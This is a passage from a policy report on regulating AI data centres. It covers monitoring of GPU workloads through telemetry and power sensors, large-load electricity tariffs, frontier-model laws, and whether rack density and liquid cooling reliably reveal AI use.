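Landlords, and operators that supply only space, power and cooling, have no readings from their tenants' chips. A compute provider such as CoreWeave usually does, because it controls the system that its customers' programs run on. Contracts like CoreWeave's with Meta restrict disclosure, so an authority would probably need a law requiring the provider to hand over the readings. If a customer split a job among several providers, one provider's readings would cover only part of it.

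Measurement is harder with bare-metal rental because the customer typically runs its own operating system on the whole server, so it may control the software that collects the readings. The provider might have to use separate management hardware instead.

The engineering firm and the bank own their machines, so they could alter the readings before anyone else saw them. The compute provider could do the same if the authority were checking the provider itself. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that today's commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use. Someone with full control of the computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and even a high-end chip such as the H100 keeps no sealed record.

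Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy figures therefore assume honest readings. To make that assumption safe when the tenant owns the hardware, they say the equipment would need

- a way to read the chip that the owner can't interfere with,
- a digital signature on each reading, so that nobody can replace it with a false or old one, and
- a check that the monitoring software is the approved version.

An operator could sometimes help by comparing the power that GPUs report with readings from its own meter. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a metered plug and subtracted the power that the GPU reported. The remainder was 68 to 80 watts with ordinary AI and scientific workloads, but 180 to 230 watts with several of the disguises, because they kept the rest of the computer busy. An operator that metered each rack might notice a similar gap, though it would be harder to see in a rack full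 of servers.

### Measuring from outside the chip

An inspector could use a sensor instead of relying on the tenant's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, using 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. They also tested four ways of disguising training. The classifier detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a test for the dip in power during the optimizer update raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

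A classifier's high accuracy on one laboratory's recordings is weak evidence that it will be accurate elsewhere. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published to new recordings from the same type of GPU. One mistook all the prompt reading for training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 per cent of the time but completely missed one of the runs with hidden training.

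In Kimpson's own method, the inspector first records the GPU's current while it does the work the tenant has declared, then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different, so the inspector doesn't have to predict how a tenant might disguise training. In a test on one H200 with one small model, the monitor found all 188 periods of hidden training that it was scored on, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

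That false-alarm rate is less certain than it sounds, because the GPU was busy for only about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. At the same rate, the 29,100 accelerators in the invented building would set off about 3,300 false alarms an hour, which would be a heavy burden.

The method also depends on a good reference recording. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor raised an alarm almost continuously while the GPU was idle, so an inspector would notice the fault. When an operator corrupted the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and then test the monitor with training they arranged themselves. They would also need to record on several days, because a monitor using one day's recording flagged 29 per cent of the same type of inference on other days.

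An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the work is undeclared. A new type of simulation at the engineering firm could set it off just as training would. The method is better suited to the compute provider's inference halls, where a few kinds of work may run for months, than to a research computer whose jobs change every day.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied how much hidden computing a power meter could rule out. Over any period,

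energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead.

The meter measures only total energy. The energy per operation varies with the type of arithmetic, the numbers involved and the chip's voltage, so the same total could come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little. On NVIDIA A100 chips, the meter could in the worst case miss hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's capacity for the declared type of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 100 because the chip does some other types of arithmetic faster. With much stricter conditions, including a rerun of the declared work, the worst-case figure fell to 5.9 per cent.

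Hidden work of even 5.9 per cent could matter in a large building. At full speed, the compute provider's 30 megawatts of accelerators would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. If the 5.9 per cent limit applied to them, hidden work could reach 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

Other proposals measure different things:

- Monfared and colleagues would send a GPU calculations to solve and time its answers. A chip that is secretly busy should answer late, but the delay wouldn't identify the other work.
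- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The company could later have to show that its declared work matched them. In a colocation building, each tenant with its own network connection might need its own device.
- *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for training in the simulated power use of a whole data centre.

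Sensors inside a tenant's servers also raise a legal problem. A landlord can let an inspector into the building, but it usually has no right to open the tenant's machines. The authority would need the tenant's consent or the legal power to inspect them. The tenant might reasonably object. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design of AI models and even users' text.

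### What is ready and what is not

Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI hardware and rated how close each was to being ready for use. The table lists the seven most relevant to a leased building, with the party best placed to apply each.

| Method | Who could apply it | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and hardware records | Compute provider | Usable now |
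| Workload classification | Compute provider | Usable now with cooperative customers; needs more engineering to resist disguise |
| Power monitoring | Operator or utility | Usable now as a rough guide; needs more engineering to identify AI |
| Inspection on site | Authority | Usable now |
| Secure counters of a chip's operations | Chip maker, at the authority's request | Needs research |
| Hardware proof of which workload ran | Chip maker, at the authority's request | Needs research |
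| Sealed enclosure with a monitoring processor | Chip or server maker, at the authority's request | Needs research |

Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against disguise. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari published experiments that partly filled that gap but didn't solve the problem of forged readings.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor between the AI chip and the rest of the computer, inside a sealed, tamper-proof box. This processor could read the data and instructions passing to and from the chip, and sign its findings so that others could trust them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) expect this to be much easier in the near term than redesigning every AI chip to the same standard. They describe a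 box that would destroy the GPU if anyone tampered with the box, which a tenant and its lenders might find hard to accept.

Imperfect protection can still be useful. Ansari argues that for ordinary companies it is enough if cheating costs more than complying. Tampering by governments with advanced laboratories should at least leave evidence that an inspector can find. A bank or an engineering firm has far less reason than a hostile state to attack its own chips, so a domestic regulator could accept simpler protection than an arms-control treaty would need.

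Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure monitoring on the chips themselves, and that it would take another four years to spread widely. If the work started now, the monitoring would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. Many data-centre leases last longer than that, so a landlord signing a 15-year lease today could require the tenant to use protected hardware once it is on sale.

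## The view that rules should target electricity use or AI developers instead

Protected monitoring hardware is years away from wide use, but some regulators may not need it. A regulator worried about strain on the grid can charge sites according to the power they draw, and one worried about dangerous models can regulate the companies that train them. Neither approach requires the landlord or the operator to find out what a tenant's machines compute.

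### Charging for power, whatever it does

A substation built for 60 megawatts costs the same whether the computers it supplies train models or process card payments. Meta told the three senators that customers should pay the full cost of their electric service according to their "energy usage profile, rather than their business type", and called this a long-standing principle of utility regulation. Microsoft supported rate classes based on patterns of energy use. Both companies have an interest in this principle because it would protect them from a surcharge on AI alone, but some state regulators have reached a similar position.

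Their main tool is the *large-load tariff*, a set of prices and conditions that a state commission approves for a utility's biggest customers. It is meant to stop households from paying for power plants and lines built for a customer that later leaves or uses less power than it promised.

The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) created such a tariff, called GS-5, for customers of the utility Dominion. The Commission had reason to act because a cost study in the case found that in 2024 Dominion earned a return of 6.28 per cent on serving the customers that will make up the new class, against 20.75 per cent on the large customers left in their old class. For transmission lines alone, the figures were 3.01 and 22.41 per cent. These figures depend on how Dominion divides its costs between classes, and the Commission has told it to develop alternative methods. Amazon,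 in contrast, pointed the senators to a study by the consultancy E3, which found that other customers were not subsidising Amazon's data centres in Virginia and three other states.

### One tariff, worked through

The GS-5 class of electricity customers starts on 1 January 2027, and its definition mentions neither AI nor data centres. It covers customers with a demand of at least 25 megawatts on one contiguous site and a *load factor* (average demand divided by peak demand) of at least 75 per cent. A steel mill that ran day and night could therefore qualify too.

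Suppose the invented building stood in Virginia and its operator signed a contract for 66 megawatts, the site's draw at a PUE of 1.10.

| Term | Rule in GS-5 | Result for the building |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 25 MW or more | 66 MW, so it qualifies |
| Load factor | At least 75% | Average demand of at least 49.5 MW |
| Contract length | 14 years, including up to four years to build up demand | A contract signed in January 2027 ends in January 2041 |
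| Minimum charge for local and long-distance lines | 85% of contracted demand | The operator always pays for at least 56.1 MW |
| Minimum charge for generation | 60% of contracted demand | The operator always pays for at least 39.6 MW |
| Collateral | $1.5 million per MW, reduced by up to 70% for good credit | Between $29.7 million and $99 million, falling each year |

If the compute provider left after five years, the site's demand would fall to about 33 megawatts, but the operator would still pay for 56.1 megawatts of line capacity and 39.6 megawatts of generation. If the operator closed the whole building, it would owe an exit fee covering nine more years of minimum charges, less any relief for capacity that passes to another customer.

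When the bank converts its servers to AI inference, the tariff applies as before, because the bank's halls stay within 15 megawatts and the operator's bill depends on metered electricity use. The tariff does not require a definition of AI or a report from the bank.

Other states have chosen different numbers. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff* (2026) announced a minimum term of 15 years for the utility's Very Large Customer class. The Commission also cut the size threshold from the utility's proposed 500 megawatts to 100, and removed an option that would have let data centres pay only 75 per cent of the cost of power plants. Microsoft had praised this class in January, three months before those changes. A 394-megawatt site like Denton would have been too small for the original proposal but is covered by the final version. The invented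 building is too small for either. Synapse's *Large Load Policy Guide* (2026), written for New Mexico's regulator, recommends minimum terms of 15 to 20 years because grid equipment lasts a long time.

The Wisconsin regulator also noted that it has no authority over how data centres are built or run, so it could hardly have enforced a rule on workloads. Its existing powers did allow it to approve a tariff.

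### Who pays in a leased building

A tariff binds whoever holds the account with the utility. In a leased building that is often the operator, which has to recover the charges from its tenants through their leases. The lease and the tariff contract may differ in length. For example, an operator with a ten-year tenant and a 14-year GS-5 contract has to find a new tenant for the last four years or pay the minimum charges itself.

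The result could change if each tenant in the invented building bought its own power. The compute provider would need about 33 megawatts and would join the class, but the engineering firm and the bank, at 16.5 megawatts each, would probably stay out, even though the building as a whole would put the same load on the grid. A regulator could prevent this by counting everything behind one grid connection together, much as Mercer County does with sites that share infrastructure.

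Large-load tariffs also treat companies differently according to their finances. Wisconsin requires data-centre developers with a credit rating below A- to post cash or lines of credit. Wisconsin Watch's *We Energies asks Wisconsin regulators to ease data center credit standards* (2026) reported the utility's complaint that this was an undue burden that could discourage investment. The Commission refused to reopen the case in July, according to *State rejects bid to reopen AI data center tariff case* (2026) by Clean Wisconsin, an environmental group that took part in the case. Such a rule can burden a young neocloud, or the operator that houses it, much more than it burdens Microsoft, even if both need the same number of megawatts.

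### Whether every megawatt is the same

A megawatt of demand places roughly the same burden on the grid whatever computing it powers, but AI training can make demand less steady. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use can rise and fall together, whereas a bank's servers handle many unrelated requests, and their ups and downs largely cancel out. Omaar and Pasricha (2026), in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, accept that rapid swings in AI demand pose new problems for grids not designed for them. They propose industry standards for smoothing demand, storing energy on site and limiting how fast a site's power use may change, with better connection terms for operators that comply.

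A utility can check all of this at the meter. It only needs to know whether a swing in demand was too large or too fast, not whether training caused it. Meta's phrase "energy usage profile" is broad enough to include how demand changes over time as well as how large it is.

AI can also help the grid, because some of its work is flexible. Google told the senators that it can shift certain tasks to another time or data centre when a local grid is under strain. Here too, a utility can pay for a promised reduction without asking how it was achieved. In a colocation building, however, the operator can't pause its tenants' machines. It would have to run its backup generators, which Equinix warns against doing regularly because of noise and emissions, or persuade the tenants to cut their use.

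### The industry's case against limits on AI buildings

The Data Center Coalition is a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as companies that lease buildings to them. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their moratorium bill, the coalition said the bill would "limit internet capacity, slow critical services" and raise costs for families and small businesses, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The coalition added that US data centres supported 4.7 million jobs in 2023 and generated $162 billion in tax revenue.

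Those totals are weak evidence of the bill's effect. They cover data centres of every kind, in a year when AI was a smaller part of the business, and the bill would leave existing buildings open. The point about internet capacity is stronger, because the bill's design test would also stop some large buildings that run no AI.

Omaar and Pasricha make a more detailed case. They work for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. They object that bans and caps target the scale of AI rather than any harm it does. They think electricity use is a problem only if it leads to something like higher bills, blackouts or pollution, and that a rule should address that result directly.

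They support this with an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will account for less than 10 per cent of the growth in the world's electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. But a global share is weak evidence about a local grid. In Virginia, the State Corporation Commission expects data centres to push demand up markedly after almost a decade of slow growth.

Their argument about household bills is stronger. In some regions, generators are paid in advance to be available, based on forecast demand, so expected AI data centres can raise bills before anyone builds them. Where generators are paid only for the electricity they deliver, the same growth doesn't cause the same jump. If this is right, a ban on AI buildings would leave the underlying problem, the market's design, in place. A large-load tariff may not solve it either. Virginia's regulator left these availability payments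 out of GS-5's minimum charge for generation, so a customer that used less electricity than it had promised would not have to cover them through that charge.

One of their own recommendations would require knowing what a building's machines do. They want federal agencies to develop measures of energy per unit of useful work, such as the amount of text a model produces per joule, for both training and inference. But a company could calculate and publish these figures for its own machines, and no permit or price would have to depend on them.

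### What a size rule cannot do

A threshold in megawatts cannot single out AI. A town that wanted to keep AI out but welcome a hospital's computers could not do so with GS-5, which treats both alike. A tariff also does not stop anyone from building, because a developer that pays the charges can have as much power as the utility can supply.

Conversely, thresholds can miss small sites. The 15-megawatt training site that could escape the moratorium bill's design test would also fall below Virginia's threshold, even though it could train a model large enough to concern European regulators.

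Supporters of size rules can answer that most local complaints are about a data centre's size rather than its computing, and that an owner can't escape a size rule by claiming to run something other than AI. A town can also ban large data centres through its zoning law. These points don't help someone who wants to slow AI itself, but for dangerous models, at least, a second kind of rule applies regardless of the building.

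### Duties that follow the developer

If the law places duties on the developer, those duties stay the same when it rents machines in Texas one year and in Norway the next. The developer can't avoid them by splitting a training run between three compute providers either, because the law counts all the operations that went into the model, regardless of where they were performed or which provider sold them.

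The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based or train their models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ training operations, or sooner if it already knows that the model will pass that threshold. It must then test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

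California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set the threshold ten times higher, which in New York means more than 10²⁶ operations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm Alston & Bird says RAISE closely follows SB 53 but adds registration. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the act, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a model above the threshold wholly or partly in New York without a current disclosure statement. Developers must renew the statement every two years and whenever ownership of the model changes.

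| Law | Training threshold | Main duties | Largest fine | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
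| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework, report on new models, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Registration is open; in force from 1 January 2027 |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the state began taking registrations in November and expects them from OpenAI and Anthropic. A week later, New York's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General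 Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

The White House opposes the state laws. President Trump issued an executive order against burdensome state AI laws eight days before New York's governor first signed RAISE, and in March 2026 the White House asked for a national standard that would override such laws. But the states' approach also has some support on the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

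If OpenAI is training a large enough model at Denton, all three laws can apply to it, since it offers its models in Europe, California and New York. They place no duties on the city, Core Scientific or CoreWeave as suppliers of land, power and machines. In the invented building, the bank and the engineering firm would have no duties under the three laws as long as they only ran finished models or simulations, but one of the compute provider's customers might. The provider's 30 megawatts of accelerators, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, would take about 50 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a start-up that rented all of them for two months could cross the American threshold. If its revenue was below $500 million, it would not have to register in New York, though it would still have some of the lighter duties.

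### Who counts the operations

These laws depend on a count of training operations that the developer works out itself. The European Commission's guidelines let the developer either estimate the count from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or multiply the most operations its chips could have performed by the share of their top speed that they achieved.

Suppose 10,000 accelerators, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run for 30 days. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of that speed, the run takes 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations and passes the EU's threshold. At 35 per cent, it takes 9.1 × 10²⁴ and doesn't. A developer could therefore make the first run appear to fall below the threshold by understating the percentage by five points.

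The compute provider's bills would confirm the number of chips and the 30-day duration. They would show that the run could have reached 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, but not that it did. To check whether it did, an official would need the chips' telemetry or the developer's own logs. If the developer had used several providers, the official would first have to know which ones. Even with rules that target developers, officials would therefore still need to look at the machines whenever a count is in doubt.

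Defenders of these laws have several replies. Very few companies can afford to train at this scale, and regulators know most of them by name, so they need to check a handful of developers instead of thousands of tenants. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, and several employees would usually know about a false count. New York's disclosure statement must contain whatever information the responsible office requires, so the office might be able to ask for a list of each model's compute providers. That would tell officials whose records to check, but nobody has yet tested how far the office's power goes.

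Developer rules also have a gap that better counting wouldn't close. A tenant could fill a hall with accelerators and use a model that its developer had published for anyone to download to commit fraud or hacking. Because the tenant hadn't trained the model, neither SB 53 nor RAISE would require the tenant to register or report. Supporters can reply that the developer had to assess the model's risks before releasing it, and that fraud and hacking are already crimes. But if the developer was below the thresholds or outside these laws' reach, only criminal law would apply, usually after the harm is done.

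## Whether rack density and cooling show what a building runs

Unlike large-load tariffs and rules for AI developers, a moratorium on AI data centres requires knowing what a particular building runs. The bill before Congress relies mainly on two physical signs at sites above 20 megawatts: a supply of 20 kilowatts to a rack, and liquid cooling. How well these signs work depends on how many AI buildings and how many other buildings have them.

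### How dense racks are now

The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 800 owners and operators worldwide. The most common density has been 4 to 5 kilowatts per rack for more than a decade. Each respondent gave the typical density at one site, and the average of these answers rose from 9 kilowatts in 2025 to more than 11 in 2026. A few new sites with typical racks above 30 kilowatts caused most of the rise. Without sites above 30 kilowatts, the average rose from 7.5 to 7.8 kilowatts.

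The table combines these results with results from Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), which draws on the same survey. The figures are percentages of sites, and some columns don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Power per rack | Typical rack, 2025 | Typical rack, 2026 | Densest rack, 2025 | Densest rack, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 kW | 74% | 69% | 32% | 25% |
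| 10 to 19 kW | 19% | 20% | 37% | 36% |
| 20 to 49 kW | 6% | 8% | 22% | 26% |
| 50 kW or more | 2% | 3% | 10% | 13% |

The moratorium bill's rack condition would apply to 11 per cent of the surveyed sites if it refers to the typical rack, but to 39 per cent if a single dense rack is enough. The true shares are probably higher, because the survey covered installed racks, while the bill also includes sites designed for denser ones.

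Many of these sites are too small for the bill to cover, but large sites are becoming more common. According to the Uptime Institute, 24 per cent of sites now have at least 30 megawatts of capacity for computers, twice the share in 2023.

AI buildings should stand out physically because GPU racks draw much more power than racks of ordinary processors. ASHRAE's *Energy and Thermal Efficiency*, guidance from an American society of heating and cooling engineers, puts older racks of ordinary processors at 5 to 10 kilowatts and GPU racks at 40 to 100 in many cases. Schulz (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System*, an article for Equinix, that GPU racks can now exceed 200 kilowatts and are heading towards 1,000. A threshold of 20 kilowatts is twice the top of ASHRAE's range for ordinary racks and half the bottom of its range for GPU racks.

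The survey counts a one-megawatt server room and a 500-megawatt campus as one site each. It can therefore suggest how many buildings a physical test would cover, but not how much of the world's computing happens in dense racks.

### How common liquid cooling is

Liquid cooling is less common than news about AI might suggest. Uptime Institute's *DLC adoption remains slow and steady* (2025) reports that 22 per cent of respondents said their organisation used direct liquid cooling. Three quarters used units at the edge of the room that blow cool air towards the racks, and many used both. Uptime Institute's *Fewer operators cite sustainability as DLC driver* (2025) gives a figure of 18 per cent for a smaller group of respondents to the same survey. Another 62 per cent were considering liquid cooling.

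The previous year's survey also found that 22 per cent of organisations used liquid cooling, and nearly half of those had it in fewer than a tenth of their racks (Uptime Institute, 2024). The share of buildings with liquid cooling could therefore be lower than 22 per cent, and the share of racks almost certainly was. Even so, one small installation would be enough for the moratorium bill's design test to cover a site above 20 megawatts.

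Operators' reasons for installing liquid cooling support treating it as a sign of AI. In the 2025 survey, 69 per cent of respondents named denser racks as a main reason for adopting it, and only 22 per cent named environmental sustainability. The usual obstacles were high cost and a lack of common standards. Uptime Institute's *Liquid cooling will not outgrow its high-density niche* (2026) argues that liquid cooling remains concentrated where air is no longer practical, and that manufacturers have designed it mainly for AI training hardware. If that is right, few owners of ordinary buildings will install it voluntarily. A mandate like the one in the Illinois bill could change this within a few years.

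A building with both dense racks and liquid cooling isn't much more likely to run AI than a building with only one of them. Owners install liquid cooling because their racks are dense, and most respondents thought it became necessary somewhere above 20 kilowatts per rack. The two signs therefore tend to appear together, even in buildings that run other dense workloads, such as weather simulations.

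### Dense buildings that run other work

Supercomputers are the clearest false positives. Operators of specialised supercomputers used direct liquid cooling before the AI boom, according to Uptime Institute's *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance* (2026). Japan's Fugaku, which scientists use to simulate weather, earthquakes and drugs, has 432 water-cooled racks and no GPUs. It drew about 30 megawatts in benchmark tests, or roughly 70 kilowatts per rack. A similar machine in the United States would meet the bill's power, density and cooling conditions.

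But in 2024, researchers also used about 13,800 of Fugaku's nearly 159,000 processors to train a language model. The racks and pipes were the same before, during and after the training, so an inspector who looked only at the building would have reached the same conclusion each time.

Bitcoin mines can also meet the design test. A mining machine typically draws 3 to 4 kilowatts, so seven of them on one set of shelves draw more than 20 kilowatts. A mine with immersion cooling would meet the test even if shelves didn't count as a server rack. In 2021, the mining company Riot announced 200 megawatts of immersion-cooled machines at Rockdale, Texas.

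Ordinary business servers are a less certain problem. Donnellan and colleagues asked which applications were driving the densest racks at each site, and respondents could choose several:

| Application | Share of respondents, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Business software, such as databases and accounting | 59% |
| High-performance computing, such as engineering and science | 27% |
| Virtual desktops | 22% |
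| Mainframe work | 21% |
| Training generative AI | 21% |
| Inference with generative AI | 21% |

The 59 per cent figure is not the share of racks above 20 kilowatts that run business software, because the densest rack at a quarter of the sites draws less than 10 kilowatts, and the owners of those sites could still answer the question. The researchers' finding that business applications lead below 50 kilowatts, while high-performance computing and AI training lead above it, is more useful. A threshold of 50 kilowatts would therefore exclude more business computing than one of 20, but it would still include supercomputers.

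Ordinary racks are also getting denser as owners replace old servers. The researchers expect most new racks of current servers to settle at around 10 kilowatts. That is half the bill's threshold, so replacement alone shouldn't push most ordinary buildings over it soon.

### AI in buildings that look ordinary

A tenant can keep accelerators below 20 kilowatts per rack by spreading them out. A server with eight Nvidia H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, and a rack holding one of these servers needs only air cooling. Arranged this way, 10,000 chips would take up 1,250 racks and use 12.5 megawatts. At 200 kilowatts per rack, the same load would need about 63 racks.

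Spreading chips out takes more floor space and cabling. These drawbacks matter less for inference, because many models run on a single server that rarely needs to exchange data with others. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results at every step, and longer connections make this slower or more expensive. Some of the newest accelerators also come as complete racks in which dozens of chips work as one, so a tenant can't split them up. The rack condition is therefore more likely to miss inference and older chips than a large training run on new ones.

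The bill's cooling condition can miss AI racks too. ASHRAE includes rear-door heat exchangers among the designs suited to dense AI racks. These exchangers use liquid to cool the air as it leaves the rack, so no liquid needs to reach the chips. A 50-kilowatt rack with such a door would probably not meet the cooling condition, although its density would still bring it under the design test.

Some inference takes place far from any large AI building. Akamai originally built its network to deliver web content from places close to users, The Next Web reported. In March 2026, the company announced a system to distribute AI inference across 4,400 locations (Akamai 2026). If 100 megawatts of computing were spread evenly over that many locations, each would have about 23 kilowatts, roughly enough for two of the eight-GPU servers. The real distribution is surely uneven, but a rule that covers only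 sites of 20 megawatts or more would miss most of a network like this.

AI companies also rent large numbers of ordinary processors, or CPUs. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to buy $11.6 billion of computing from Akamai over seven years, or almost $1.7 billion a year. The agreement centres on CPU work, according to *Akamai shares jump more than 20% on $11.6B Anthropic computing deal* (Riley, 2026). By comparison, Anthropic's 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts from TeraWulf in Hawesville, Kentucky, should bring TeraWulf about $950 million a year. The comparison is rough because the Akamai price includes the use of computers and the lease is for space and power, but it suggests that CPU work is a substantial part of what an AI company buys.

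One likely reason is the growth of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The model may run on accelerators in one building while ordinary processors in another run the programs it writes and the web pages it opens. An analyst quoted in KSL's *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic* (2026) linked continued investment in infrastructure to such "agentic workloads". A legislature would have to decide whether the second building runs AI. The bill's use test might cover it, but its racks would be indistinguishable from those in a building that runs a shop's website.

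Some of Akamai's other customers do need dense racks. It is supplying one of them, a US technology company, with several thousand Nvidia GPUs in a data centre designed for high-density power. A physical test could identify that building but could easily miss the ones that serve Anthropic.

### Buildings outlast their first use

Before tenants arrive, a building's wiring and cooling show only what it could run, because the operator chooses them for tenants it hopes to attract, who may not come. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 52 per cent of respondents said their site had built or upgraded space for high-density computing in the past year, and 70 per cent planned to do so in the next year. Some of this space will be used for AI and some for databases or simulations.

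ASHRAE advises designers of AI data centres to keep room for ordinary processors at lower density, because the move away from traditional computing will take time and many inference workloads will probably use less power per rack. A developer who followed this advice would build one site with both dense liquid-cooled halls and lower-density air-cooled ones, and the mix of work could change without altering the building.

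Operators also refit old halls. About 29 per cent of the surveyed sites, including some that also built new space, had upgraded existing space for dense computers within a year. If Denton had classified its bitcoin-mining buildings only when they opened, the classification would have been wrong after Core Scientific converted them.

The wiring and pipes in a leased data centre might stay the same while the tenant replaces its computers several times, particularly if the operator installed more capacity than the first machines needed. Donnellan and colleagues found that operators replace servers after about 41 months on average, so a tenant on this schedule would replace its machines four times during a 15-year lease. Software can change the use of a site even sooner, which helps explain why Google told the senators that the uses of its sites change over time.

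A permit system could require a new inspection whenever an operator upgrades the electricity supply to the racks or adds liquid cooling. This would catch a conversion like Denton's, but it would miss a bank that put inference machines into racks with spare power, or a supercomputing centre that trained a model on its existing processors.

### Training and inference use the same halls

An accelerator that draws 1,000 watts gives off about 1,000 watts of heat, which the building's cooling system has to remove whether the chip is used to train a model or to answer users' questions. An engineer who designs for the chip's maximum power will choose much the same wires, pipes and pumps for either use.

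Companies such as CoreWeave also want to use the same machines to train and run models. Akamai describes its planned network of thousands of Nvidia GPUs as one platform for adjusting models, which counts as training, and for running them.

The survey suggests that dense racks are becoming even less useful for telling training from inference. In 2025, 14 per cent of respondents named generative AI inference as a reason for their densest racks. A year later, 21 per cent did, the same share that named training.

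Other features, such as location and backup power, give weak clues about whether a building runs training or inference. A site far from cities suits training better than inference that must respond quickly. A training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, so its owner may need fewer backup generators than a company that serves customers all day. But an owner may choose a remote site for its cheap power and use it for inference that isn't urgent, or buy generators so that it can rent the hall to any tenant. A rule that treats training and inference differently would need evidence from the machines or their users.

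### What a physical sign is worth

Even a sign that nearly every AI building has can be poor evidence if many other buildings have it too. Suppose a regulator looks at 100 large buildings, of which 60 run AI. The sign appears on 95 per cent of the AI buildings and 40 per cent of the others. Of the buildings with the sign, the share that run AI is

(60 × 95%) ÷ (60 × 95% + 40 × 40%) = 57 ÷ 73 ≈ 78%.

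The sign has raised the regulator's confidence from 60 per cent to 78. Now suppose that owners of ordinary buildings install denser wiring to attract future tenants, until 90 per cent of those buildings show the sign. The calculation becomes

57 ÷ (57 + 36) = 57 ÷ 93 ≈ 61%.

The sign still appears in 57 of the 60 AI buildings, but it is now almost useless as evidence, because a building chosen at random would have a 60 per cent chance of running AI anyway.

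The table adds two more cases. In one, AI companies also move much of their inference into ordinary-looking buildings. In the other, the regulator uses a stricter sign, such as 50-kilowatt racks. All the percentages are invented, since nobody appears to have measured the real ones.

| Case | AI buildings with the sign | Other buildings with the sign | Buildings with the sign that run AI | Buildings without the sign that run AI |
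|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 57 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 78% | 11% |
| Ordinary buildings adopt it | 57 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 61% | 43% |
| AI also moves to ordinary-looking buildings | 42 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 54% | 82% |
| Stricter sign | 42 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 91% | 33% |

In the third case, a building without the sign is more likely to run AI than a building with it. The stricter sign produces far fewer false positives, but it misses 18 AI buildings instead of three. A legislature would prefer the stricter sign if it wants to avoid stopping a weather centre by mistake, and the looser one if it wants to let no AI building through, at least until ordinary buildings adopt the feature that the looser sign relies on.

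The result also depends on how common AI is among the buildings, as it does with a classifier's alarms. If ten of the 100 ran AI and the starting rates stayed the same, about 46 would show the sign, and only 21 per cent of those would run AI. A test that worked fairly well among new large campuses could therefore do badly in a city full of older data centres.

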